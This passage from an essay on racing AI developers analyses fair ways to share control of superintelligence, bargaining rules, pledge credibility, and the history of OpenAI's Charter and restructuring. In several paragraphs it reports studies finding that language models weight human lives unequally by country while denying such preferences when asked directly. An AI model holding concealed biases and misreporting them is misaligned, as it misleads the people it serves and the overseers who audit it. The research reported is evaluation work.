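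The commenter accepts that superintelligence would create so much wealth that people who mainly want happy, ordinary lives would not miss their old advantages. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and those wishes compete however rich everyone becomes.

Commenters on *Moral Alignment* had a similar argument. A sceptic expected any real bargain to give far too much weight to powerful people, such as heads of state and employees of AI companies. The sceptic knew of no negotiation that had ended with everyone in the world counting equally, and pointed out that most democracies don't count even their own people equally. The defender of equal votes replied that one vote per living person was still the most obvious rule. The defender argued that anything more complicated would start a fight over details, and people might race to build the AI instead of settling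 it. A simple rule would also, in the defender's view, be easier to check in the AI's instructions.

Both may be right. Equal votes could be the easiest rule to think of, and the strongest parties could still refuse it, just as players in the skyscraper game could all see which building was more famous and still fail to meet there.

But the commenter's alternative has a serious problem too. If people receive influence in proportion to the trouble they could cause, a developer can increase its share by becoming more dangerous before the talks begin, which gives it a new reason to hurry. Equal weights are appealing largely because they don't reward anyone for getting ahead. A compromise might give everyone the same basic vote and pay the powerful in money or resources. Bostrom's argument about diminishing returns suggests that a tiny fraction of the gains would satisfy many of them, but this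 would not satisfy those who want control.

### If most people turned out to be cruel

Equal weights also worry people who don't particularly want power. Arbital gives a hypothetical in which 90% of humanity, fully informed and after long reflection, would support a world where they had rights themselves but could create artificial people and hurt them. The majority would enjoy this so much that their preference would outweigh even strong opposition from the minority.

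In that case, most of the reasons for sharing control would disappear. The project's sponsors could not think it fair to everyone, because the artificial people would be suffering. Refusing to share control would not betray their supporters, because in this example the cruel majority neither helped the project nor gave it permission. The sponsors also could not think the majority's judgement wiser than their own.

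The entry's remedy is the veto for the project's contributors. To stop them from rejecting an outcome just because they would prefer another, the AI would remove from its model of them any thought about what would happen after a rejection. The modeled contributors would then judge only whether the outcome was too horrible to allow.

If they did reject it, the AI's second attempt would leave out wishes that showed no concern for others. Arbital defends this as poetic justice, since people who think it is acceptable to disregard others can hardly complain when others leave them out.

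The second attempt is still impartial in form, because the same test of concern for others applies to everybody, including the contributors. The veto is not impartial, and much would depend on how the AI measured each contributor's help. Arbital suggests a mixture of what people achieved, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much they did compared with what they could have done. If only achievement counted, the largest investor might dominate. If effort relative to means counted most, a student who gave a tenth of their savings might have as much say as a billionaire who did the same.

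Extending the veto to rivals could make it much more likely to be used. If five developers each had an independent 10% chance of finding the outcome intolerable, the chance that at least one would block it would be 41%, compared with 10% for a single developer.

The alternative is to exclude cruel people from the start. In the discussion under *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, one commenter warned that excluding anybody makes a target harder to agree on and might lead people to go to war. The commenter thought that excluding those who want others to suffer forever would be safe, since hardly anyone would defend them. That is probably true of the most extreme cases, but once developers accept that some people's wishes should not count, each has an incentive to describe its opponents' wishes as extreme.

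### A lottery that rewards malice

An impartial rule can still favour cruel people. In Bostrom's imaginary parliament, a lottery gives everybody the same chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this lottery would let a small group that sincerely wanted a hell for everyone else demand the whole future.

The general formula shows how few such people it takes. Let p be the share of people who want the hell, and let h be how many times worse hell is than heaven is good. To everyone else, heaven is worth 1 and having nothing is worth 0, so the lottery is worth

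(1 − p) − hp.

This falls to zero when p is 1/(1 + h). When h is 100, that is one person in 101, or just under 1%.

A smaller group could also demand a large share. If the group is 0.5% of people, the lottery is worth 0.995 − 0.5, or 0.495, to everyone else, so they would accept any deal worth at least that much to them. If the whole future is worth 1 to them and part of it is worth proportionally less, the group could demand slightly more than half of the future. A group of the same size that wanted resources for itself, but didn't want to harm anyone, could demand just 0.5%. Wanting to hurt others would therefore increase the group's share about 100 times.

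The discussion of *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* gives less extreme examples. Steve wants everyone else punished but will accept extra influence over distant galaxies instead, and the more severe the punishment he wants, the more influence he gets. Todd and Jeff are animal rights activists whom nobody could tell apart in an ordinary political conversation, but Todd wants animals to stop suffering, whereas Jeff wants to punish people who refuse to adopt the correct morality. In the parliament, one Jeff could have more power than many Todds.

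Dropping the lottery, which favours the cruel, means choosing another starting point for the bargaining. The most realistic one is whatever the parties would do without a deal. As a commenter in the same discussion pointed out, people negotiate only if they expect a better result than they could get alone, and a state with a powerful army might expect to do very well alone. This starting point therefore favours the powerful, because weak parties could ask for very little before the strong ones preferred force.

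### Fair rules that disagree

Rivals could agree on whose interests count and where bargaining starts, and still find that different fair rules lead to different divisions. Suppose a large laboratory and a small one are dividing 100 units of computing power. If they don't agree, they will race, which is worth the same as 40 units to the large laboratory and 10 to the small one. Haste and the risk of disaster destroy the value of the other 50. The small laboratory has better uses for computing power, so it produces twice as much good with each unit.

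They might simply take 50 units each. Or they might aim for the greatest total good, in which case the small laboratory should have all 100. A third option is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Each side's gain is the difference between what a deal gives it and what it would have without one, and Nash's rule picks the deal that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. If the large laboratory gets x units, it gains x − 40. The small one gets 100 − x units, which is 90 − x more than racing is worth to it, and each is worth double. The product is therefore

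2(x − 40)(90 − x),

which is largest halfway between 40 and 90, when x is 65.

| Rule | Large laboratory | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 |
| Greatest total good | 0 | 100 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 65 | 35 |
| No deal, so they race | Worth 40 | Worth 10 |

All of these rules are impartial in that none names either laboratory, and if the two swapped circumstances, they would also swap shares. The rules would all pass Yudkowsky's test of deleting the adviser's name, but each laboratory can immediately see which rule suits it.

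The Nash solution has the advantage that rivals need not agree on whose satisfaction is worth more. Doubling the small laboratory's benefit doubles the whole product and leaves the best value of x unchanged. The drawback is that the rule rewards whoever would do better in a race. If the large laboratory improved its position so that racing was worth 60 units to it, and nothing else changed, its share would rise from 65 to 75.

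The large laboratory would refuse the greatest-total rule, because it would get nothing under that rule and would do better by racing. Both laboratories prefer either of the other two rules to a race, but they can still fail to agree on one, even though the rules differ by only 15 units for each laboratory. The large laboratory can accept 50 units or hold out for 65, and it does better on average by holding out if it thinks the small one has more than a 40% chance of giving way. The small laboratory can accept 35 units or hold out for 50, and it should hold out if it thinks the large one has more than a 62.5% chance of giving way. If both are that confident, they will race and lose the equivalent of 50 units between them.

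Impartiality leaves only one serious dispute about how to divide the 100 units, which is whether the large laboratory gets 50 or 65. Otherwise, each laboratory might have demanded all of them. Impartiality does much less to narrow the question of who counts. The American share of influence differs by a factor of about six between Alice's rule and Carol's, and humans might be a small minority under Bob's. Developers would find it easiest to agree on equal votes for everyone alive if none of them had much more power than the others, or if they chose the rule before any of them was clearly ahead.

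## What would make a pledge believable to a rival

A developer that intends to keep all the gains from AI for itself has as much reason to promise to share them with humanity as a developer that means it. If rivals believe the promise, they may slow down while the developer doesn't. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that bind nobody and require the speaker to give up nothing. Cheap talk works well between people who want the same thing, since someone who tells a friend where to meet gains nothing by lying. But a developer that wants everything for itself could gain a lot from a false pledge, so rivals learn very little from hearing a developer make one.

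Suppose, as an invented example, that 30 of every 100 developers are sincere and all 100 make a pledge. A rival who hears one of these pledges should still think there is a 30% chance that it is sincere. Now suppose that 90% of sincere developers would take a step that requires a sacrifice, but only 20% of insincere ones would. Then 27 sincere developers and 14 insincere ones take the step, so a rival who sees a developer take it should raise its estimate to about 66%.

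### How much belief it takes

The 2013 race model gives a rough idea of what that change is worth. As an illustration, suppose that enmity would be 0.1 towards a rival that kept its pledge and 1 towards a rival that broke it. If each team thinks there is a probability p that the other will keep its pledge, average enmity is

e = 0.1p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.9p.

The table shows the risk of disaster when µ is 0.5 and no team knows anyone's capability.

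| Chance that rivals give the pledge | Enmity | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 25% | 0.78 | 68% | 87% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 55% | 82% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 23% | 69% |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0% | 47% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0% | 0% |

With two teams, the risk disappears once belief reaches about 83%. With five, it disappears only when everyone is certain.

An increase in belief also lowers the risk more when belief is already high. Between two teams, raising p from 0 to 10% lowers the risk by less than 3 percentage points, while raising it from 70% to 80% lowers it by about 22 points. Solid evidence about a company that its rivals already half believe could therefore do a lot, whereas a warm statement from a company that nobody trusts does almost nothing. If both teams took the costly step in the earlier example, the risk would fall from 66% to 39%.

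### Making a false promise expensive

*Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) explains that a signal can be informative even between parties who distrust each other, but only if faking it would leave the faker worse off overall. A billion-dollar donation to charity doesn't show that a company is generous, because a greedy company would also make it if it expected the donation to help it win a trillion dollars.

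The developer could instead accept a penalty that applies only if it breaks its word, an approach political scientists call tying hands. A developer that means to keep its pledge then expects to lose nothing. In a model of states in a crisis, *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) finds that this kind of penalty works better than spending money up front if the penalty can be made large enough, and that spending up front works better if it can't.

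When a pledge concerns superintelligence, the penalty for breaking it may well be too small to make it believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure others that it would not exploit a decisive lead in AI. Leaders who break public promises usually lose support at home and standing abroad, but the gains from exploiting such a lead could look enormous, and foreign disapproval might hardly matter to a country that far ahead. The paper concludes that public promises would probably not be credible on their own.

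Financial penalties have the same weakness. If a company would gain $10 trillion by breaking a pledge, and there is only a 5% chance that anyone could still make the winner pay, the penalty needed to deter it would be $200 trillion, more than the world produces in a year.

To make its pledge believable, a developer has to give something up before it wins. It could let outsiders control some of its computing power, or give an independent body the right to halt a training run. These steps would slow and inconvenience a sincere developer somewhat, but they could ruin the plans of a developer that meant to take over.

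Rivals can also learn from what a company does without intending to send a signal. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) points out that organisations send such signals through their ordinary business, and suggests judging trustworthiness by more than explicit commitments, whose credibility is hard to assess in AI.

### A promise that someone can enforce

People can enforce a promise only if they can tell when it applies. The windfall clause takes effect when a company's profits reach a stated share of world output, which accountants can measure. OpenAI's 2018 offer to help another project applies only if that project is value-aligned, safety-conscious and close to AGI, and competitors could easily dispute all three conditions. A general pledge to benefit humanity doesn't specify when the company must act, so the company can delay indefinitely without breaking it.

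Someone must also have the right to sue if a developer breaks its pledge. Courts generally hear contract disputes from the people who signed, and sometimes from others they clearly meant to benefit, but a judge might hesitate to let any of eight billion beneficiaries sue. The pledge could name an enforcer, such as a charity, a public official or a rival laboratory. A rival would have the money, expertise and motive to go to court, although it might also sue just to slow a competitor down. The enforcer would need a court order halting the breach within days or weeks, because compensation five years later would come too late.

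Rivals have little reason to rely on a pledge that a board can rewrite next month. Altman's promise to be open about changes to OpenAI's principles would give rivals some warning but would not stop the changes. A stronger pledge would require the enforcer's consent to any change, or a long period of notice of one. Twelve months' notice would protect rivals if a lead took years to become decisive, but not if it took six months. A pledge that can never change is also risky, because nobody yet knows the best way to build an AI that serves everyone. A sensible compromise might let the developer change its methods freely but not increase its own share of the benefits or its say in decisions.

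Industries have tried policing themselves, with mixed results. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, compare two American schemes: Responsible Care in the chemical industry and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, which they suggest may be because it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the scheme and impose meaningful sanctions.

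### Promising only if rivals promise too

A developer that keeps its promises while others break theirs may simply lose. Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, set out when a company would take that chance. Let p be the probability that the other company cooperates, which in their paper means developing AI responsibly. Cooperating is worth a to a company if the other cooperates too and b if it doesn't. Defecting is worth c if the other cooperates and d if it doesn't. The company should cooperate if

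pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

They derive five factors from this that make cooperation more likely: more trust (a higher p), more to gain from cooperating together (a higher a), less to lose from cooperating when the other defects (a higher b), less to gain from defecting when the other cooperates (a lower c), and a worse result when both defect (a lower d).

Trust may not be enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each of two companies gets 80 if both cooperate, 30 if both defect, 90 if it defects while the other cooperates, and 10 if it cooperates while the other defects. Defecting is then better whatever the other company does, so even complete trust would not produce cooperation. If a penalty for exploiting a cooperative rival cuts the 90 to 70, each company will cooperate if it is more than 67% sure that the other will. If the payoff for cooperating with a rival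 that defects also rises from 10 to 25, the threshold falls to 33%.

A believable benefit pledge works mainly by raising b, and Askell and colleagues tie this part of the calculation to enmity in a footnote.

Trust between companies can spiral in either direction, because a company that sees a rival trusting it less should trust that rival less in return. Some of the damage could be accidental, such as when a company underinvests in safety without realising it, or when an agreement is too unclear for anyone to say whether a company has broken it. If companies are a little forgiving, they can stop one mistake from ending cooperation.

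Conditional promises reduce the danger of being the only one to keep a promise. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues modelled such promises in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), using a two-company race much like the one people later played in the online experiment. In their main example, careless development is again one and a half times as fast as careful development, and a careless winner loses everything with probability r.

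In the model, two careful companies share the prize. If both are careless, they reach it 1.5 times as fast but lose it with probability r. Both therefore do better by being careful if 1.5(1 − r) is less than 1, which means that r is more than a third. But companies in the model copy whichever strategies earn the most, and carelessness spreads whenever r is below about 78%. When r is between a third and about 78%, the companies end up careless although they would all be better off careful.

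Han and colleagues then let companies pledge to be careful. A pledge took effect only if both companies made it. If one company broke it, the other could slow it down but would lose some of its own speed by doing so. An outside institution could also slow down the company that broke the pledge. Companies that refused to pledge could be careless without being punished.

In much of the range where carelessness was harmful but tempting, the most successful companies made the pledge, kept it and punished those who broke it. They were also careless when competing with companies that refused to pledge, so nobody could exploit their caution by staying outside the agreement. Some companies that pledged and then cheated survived when punishing them slowed the punisher just as much. Development was safer when punishment slowed the cheat more and the punisher less. Punishment by an institution gave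 similar results, though smaller penalties worked less well.

The paper mainly compares punishment combined with pledges to punishment alone. Adding pledges reduced careless development where it was harmful. Where the risk was low and speed was useful, pledges also prevented over-regulation, because companies could openly decline to sign. The main comparison does not cover pledges without punishment, but some cheats survived even with punishment, which suggests that a pledge with no penalty would attract many more.

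Each company in this model could see whether the other had been careful in the previous round, but it is much harder to see what a company is training its AI to serve. A conditional benefit pledge is also morally awkward, because a company that will serve humanity only if its competitors do is letting them decide whether humanity gets its share. The company could avoid this by promising everyone a basic share unconditionally and making only the rest depend on its rivals.

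### What a rival could inspect

Some AI companies publish the rules they want their models to follow, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. A rival could check these documents for favouritism, such as a rule that the company's orders override everyone else's interests, and compare versions to see what had changed. But the documents only describe what a company says it wants from certain models, and the company could train an unreleased research system to serve other interests.

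Training records would be better evidence. They include the data, the instructions to the people or AI systems that grade a model's answers, and the behaviour that earned high grades. An inspector could check whether these matched the published rules. But the records would contain many of a company's most valuable secrets, and an inspector might not notice if some records were missing.

Askell and colleagues accept that full openness is rarely a good idea, for safety, security, legal and commercial reasons. They suggest partial measures, such as inviting visitors into the laboratory or paying outsiders to find faults in a system. Rivals could open up in small steps, each waiting for the other to match it, so that neither would gain much by stopping early. Without some way to check that the others are complying, rivals may not agree to anything. Askell and colleagues note that some parties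 have cited the difficulty of monitoring autonomous weapons as a reason to refuse strict rules on them.

### Testing whether a model values people equally

A rival can test a model that is on sale without the developer's records. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave language models pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of people in different countries being saved from a terminal illness, and had them answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders, because models often favour whichever comes first. They then used thousands of answers to calculate the outcome scores that best predicted each model's choices.

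To compare lives in different countries, they fitted a curve to the scores. The value of saving N people from a country was

U(N) = a ln N + b,

where a shows how much the number of people matters and b depends on the country. The exchange rate is the ratio of numbers that gives two countries the same score. OpenAI's GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. If someone asks the model outright, it may deny having any such preference.

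If this is right, a company could sincerely promise to serve everyone equally and still sell a model that favors some people over others. Mazeika and colleagues found these preferences in models that had already been through their developers' usual safety training.

However, the ratios are less precise than they look. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate is the exponential of the difference in b divided by a. When a is 0.5, a difference of 1.15 in b becomes a ratio of ten to one. A model whose answers depend little on numbers can therefore seem to value people very unequally because of a fairly small preference for one country. The questions also leave it unclear whether the people in the rejected option would die.

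Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison with GPT-4o for every pair of 11 countries. On a scale with no neutral point, it again favoured some countries over others. When they added "No preference", it chose that every time. Other models also often choose neutral answers when they are available. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models on other questions about their preferences, and they gave such answers between 48% and 100% of the time.

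This weakens the original finding but does not refute it. A model with no preference should split its forced choices evenly, so a consistent lean toward one option still needs an explanation. "No preference" could also be a polite answer that the model learned in training, like its denials. Forced choices also matter in practice, because an AI that allocates vaccines or ambulances will often have to make them.

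Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that the answers depend on the task the model is given. They asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad order hardly changed, but rankings within the human life category were among the least stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for none of the regions in the news, Reddit and no-task settings.

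Rivals may also learn little about a new model from results for an earlier one. In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, Arctotherium (2025), a pseudonymous blogger with strong political views on the subject, reran the country test on newer models. GPT-5 valued lives almost equally across countries, but GPT-5 Mini, from the same company, did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to GPT-4o's pattern. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the blogger used different measures for different models and could not afford to let them reason before answering.

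Testers must also decide what equal treatment means. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) found that models set different compensation for a one-hour delay in different countries. Wages and living costs justify some of the variation, but paying people differently for the same lost hour can also seem unfair, and the paper does not resolve the question. A company and its rival could therefore disagree about whether the same result broke a pledge.

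Rivals may care more about whether a model favours its developer than about nationality. For the Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026) asked more recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which of two companies they would rather work for, support and see gain influence. The team asked similar questions about people and countries, and reports clear differences in whom the models favour and trust. A consistent preference for its own developer would be a bad sign in a model that is supposed to serve everyone, but finding no such preference would be only weak reassurance, because the dashboard drops refusals and, like the earlier test, forces a choice. It also cannot test models that a company keeps to itself.

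### When the developer means it but the AI does something else

Developers can change these preferences to some extent. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, even in situations the training had not covered. But they based the simulated citizens on United States census data, so even a perfect result would have represented only Americans. Changing how a model answers questions is also much easier than ensuring that a superintelligence keeps serving everyone when nobody can correct it.

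If a developer can't give its AI the goals it intends, even a sincere pledge fails. A court can order a company to pay damages, but it can't order an AI to have those goals. Penalties, trustees and inspections of the company's plans would all show that the company was trying to keep its promise, but the AI could still break it.

If two developers in a race share a target and both think each AI has a 60% chance of following it, each developer values its own success and the other's at 60% of what they would otherwise be worth. Enmity therefore remains 0.1, and neither developer has a new reason to hurry.

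Trouble starts when each trusts its own methods more. Suppose each gives its own AI an 80% chance of following the target and the other's 50%. Enmity is then

1 − 0.9 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.44.

With two teams and µ at 0.5, haste alone now adds a 43% risk of disaster, even though both pledges are sincere and both teams know this. Better contracts would not reduce that risk, and the developers would need to compare their safety methods. Askell and colleagues recommend joint safety research partly because it would show each developer what the other was doing. Even if the research improved neither AI, it could make the race safer by convincing each developer that its rival was no more likely to fail than itself.

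## What developers have pledged and what became of it

A rival could rely on a company's pledge to benefit humanity more easily if the company stated when it would have to act, and if outsiders could enforce the pledge. Leading AI companies have rarely offered either. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and finds their missions remarkably similar, since all three promise to benefit humanity.

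Microsoft, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI describe their aims differently. Microsoft's mission is to empower every person and organisation on the planet, and its AI division says superintelligence should stay under human control. Mark Zuckerberg promised in a July 2025 letter that Meta would bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. xAI says it aims to understand the universe.

| Company | Who is to benefit | What it promises | What triggers it | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
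|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All of humanity | To use its influence over AGI for everyone's benefit, and to help a careful rival that is close to AGI | For the help, a suitable rival coming close to AGI | Two state attorneys general, for the charity's legal duties; nobody named for the Charter | OpenAI, for the Charter; the charity's legal purpose is harder to change |
| Anthropic | Humanity, in the long term | To develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly | Nothing specified | Shareholders, in court; a trust that elects most directors | The board and shareholders, with the founders casting most votes |
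| Google DeepMind | Humanity | To build AI responsibly | Nothing specified | Nobody named | Google |
| Microsoft | Every person and organisation | To help them achieve more and keep AI under human control | Nothing specified | Nobody named | Microsoft |
| Meta | Everyone | To give people a personal superintelligence | Nothing specified | Nobody named | Meta, which Zuckerberg controls |
| xAI | Nobody named | To understand the universe | Nothing specified | Nobody named | SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 |

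Only OpenAI has promised to do something specific for a competitor, so the other companies could race as hard as they liked without clearly breaking their pledges.

The companies differ more in their legal forms than in their slogans. OpenAI began as a charity. A charity's directors must serve its charitable purpose and answer to a state attorney general if they don't. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation.

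Lévesque concludes that these differences have mattered little, because all three companies resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest. She points to the cost of training and running AI. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it needs investors. But the three companies also differ in age, size and leadership, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of legal form. OpenAI's history is better evidence, because the organisation changed its legal form several times while keeping roughly the same mission.

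### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI stated that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests first, like the one a trustee owes to a child whose money they manage. OpenAI expected to need a lot of money, but promised to minimise conflicts of interest that could get in the way of broad benefit. It also promised to avoid helping anyone concentrate power unduly.

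OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause responds to a worry that the late stages of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

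This is an unusually strong promise. A developer that kept it would let a rival win, as someone who cared only about the outcome should be willing to do. The promise would also reassure a careful rival that slowing down to run more tests would not let OpenAI overtake it.

But the Charter doesn't specify who decides whether a rival shares OpenAI's values, takes enough care and is close enough to AGI. Presumably OpenAI would, though it would also be deciding whether to give up its own business. Nor does the Charter define assistance, which could mean lending a rival computing power, handing over research, sending staff or merging with it. These would require very different sacrifices from OpenAI. It is also unclear whether the rival would have to accept the help, or whether OpenAI could start competing again if the rival became careless.

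Even the suggested trigger is ambiguous, because "success" could mean reaching AGI first or reaching it at all. If three equally advanced laboratories were each almost certain to reach AGI within two years, each would have about a one-in-three chance of being first. Under the first meaning, none would meet the trigger, because the clause applies only when one project is clearly ahead, not in a close race. Under the second, all three would meet it, and OpenAI would have to choose which rival to help.

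A year later, OpenAI made the promise harder to keep. According to Tech Brew, Dario Amodei, who then worked there, had pressed for the clause, which he called "merge and assist", and made keeping it his top safety demand when Microsoft was negotiating its 2019 investment. Altman agreed, but as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger, according to a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Amodei recalled thinking that 80% of the Charter had just been betrayed. By this account, Altman at first denied that the provision existed, and he told the magazine that he didn't remember the exchange.

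Microsoft's veto let an investor with a financial stake in OpenAI's success block a merger with a rival, the most complete form of help OpenAI could offer. The clause remained in force, since OpenAI could still have helped a rival without merging. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, now one of the rivals OpenAI might have to assist.

### Whether the trigger has been met

A 2026 blog post argued that OpenAI should already have stopped competing. According to daily.dev's summary, *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, Altman's predictions by then put AGI about two years away, while OpenAI's main models trailed those of Anthropic and Google in public rankings. If so, a rival seems likely to reach AGI first. The *New Yorker* writers made a related point about June 2025, when Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started". They suggested that this was arguably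 the moment when the Charter called for OpenAI to begin working with competitors.

OpenAI could reply that rankings compare only released models, and the strongest systems may be unreleased. Rankings also change every few weeks, and it would be foolish to close a company over a competitor's brief lead. OpenAI could add that a two-year forecast for the whole field doesn't imply that any one project has a better-than-even chance, and that the Charter offers that figure only as an example of a trigger.

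These replies are reasonable, but OpenAI could give them in almost any future race. It could always say that its best system was still secret or that its next one would regain the lead.

OpenAI could also deny that its rivals are value-aligned and safety-conscious. That would be awkward to say about Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded largely over concerns about safety, or about Google DeepMind, whose stated mission is nearly the same as OpenAI's. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter about OpenAI's restructuring, called on the authorities to ask the company whether it considered other leading developers mission-aligned, and whether humanity would be in danger if one of them built AGI first. Competitors could learn from a public answer what they had to change to qualify for help.

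The blog post shows that the clause is too vague to settle the matter, but not that OpenAI has clearly broken it. The difference hardly matters to a rival deciding whether to slow down, because a promise gives little protection if OpenAI can always interpret it as not applying.

### The cap on profits and its removal

OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity to avoid the pressures of profit, and donors gave it $130.5 million. By 2019 its leaders had decided this was far too little. They said the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, and that they would need to invest billions of dollars in computers and staff. So the charity set up a for-profit company under its control.

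The new company capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first round, and anything above the cap would go to the charity. Investors and employees also signed agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. The Charter was then more than a public statement, because the people with the most to gain from ignoring it had accepted this risk in writing.

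OpenAI's defense of the cap closely matches the theory of racing. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI said the cap was meant to remove any incentive to capture value without limit and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. It listed the stop-and-assist clause and the charity's control as further checks on its incentives. In May 2023, Altman told Congress that the structure kept the company focused on its mission.

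Investors disliked OpenAI's capped-profit structure. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that in late 2024 they put in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without profit caps. OpenAI said it agreed mainly because of competition. It argued in a court filing that all its significant competitors could offer ordinary shares, which attracted investors and skilled staff.

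The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company. Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

The table gives a simplified example of how the change affected the prize. It compares a 26% stake for the charity with hypothetical caps that limit everyone else to $100 billion in total. OpenAI's earliest investors alone could have earned roughly that much, according to documents reported in 2024, but later investors would have raised the total.

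| Total value created | Charity's part with the cap | Charity's part with 26% | Everyone else's part with the cap | Everyone else's part with 74% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | $20 billion | $31 billion | $100 billion | $89 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion | $100 billion | $740 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.9 trillion | $2.6 trillion | $100 billion | $7.4 trillion |

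The OpenAI Foundation does better with shares than under the profit cap if OpenAI is moderately successful, but private owners gain many times more than they would have under the cap if OpenAI builds something that transforms the economy. The Foundation also received a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which could narrow the gap. Even so, because of the change, the private reward for winning increased most in the outcomes where a race would be most dangerous.

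### The fight over the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI originally planned to go further and end the charity's control of the company. In April 2025, *Not for Private Gain* asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, and about ten former OpenAI employees.

They objected that the plan would replace a duty to the public with a duty to balance the public's interests against those of shareholders. The attorneys general could enforce the duty to the public, but only shareholders, who would usually want more profit, could sue over the duty to balance. They also warned that the charity might lose its claim to profits above the cap and to AGI itself, and asked whether the new company would keep the stop-and-assist clause.

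OpenAI had promised that its plan would result in one of the best-resourced charities in history, with programmes in health care, education and science. The signatories replied that no sum of money could advance OpenAI's purpose as much as control of a leading AI company. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spending the proceeds on other good causes.

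In answer to OpenAI's argument about competition, they said that its structure was meant to come with competitive disadvantages and that its purpose was never to win market share. They argued that OpenAI's claim that staying ahead served the mission assumed humanity would be better off if OpenAI built AGI before its competitors. In their view, the main reason to believe that was the charitable duty OpenAI now wanted to drop. They added that if OpenAI was worried about China, it could give its computing power, staff and research to another American company.

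This argument is strong as a reading of OpenAI's stated purpose but weaker as practical advice, since a charity that lost its investors and best researchers might soon control a company that no longer mattered. OpenAI had a real problem but, as the letter pointed out, OpenAI never explained why solving it required ending the charity's control as well as the profit caps.

The objections had some effect. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control. The company became a public benefit corporation in October under a written agreement with California. On safety and security, its directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

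*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year later, accepts that the Foundation met the minimum requirements for control but argues that it ignored their intent. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so those nine are supposed to supervise themselves. The agreement required the Foundation to add one director who served only the charity. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

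Gioino says the Foundation ceded 74% of control, but this confuses ownership with control. The Foundation owns about a quarter of the shares but still has the legal power to direct the company. It is unclear whether nine directors with two jobs would use that power against the company's interests.

The OpenAI Foundation's own work looks much as the letter predicted. The first two programmes it lists are curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Both could do a lot of good, but neither gives rival developers a reason to race less.

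### What Microsoft gets if OpenAI succeeds

In 2023, Altman also told Congress that OpenAI had reserved AGI for the charity to govern. That reservation depended largely on a contract with Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the contract from start to finish. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only some of its "pre-AGI" technology. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI reached AGI.

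The companies then had to decide what would count as AGI. The Charter's definition, which depends on what counts as "most economically valuable work", was too loose for a contract worth billions. According to reports in December 2024, they had privately agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under that definition, the technology would have passed to the charity only after OpenAI's systems could generate those profits.

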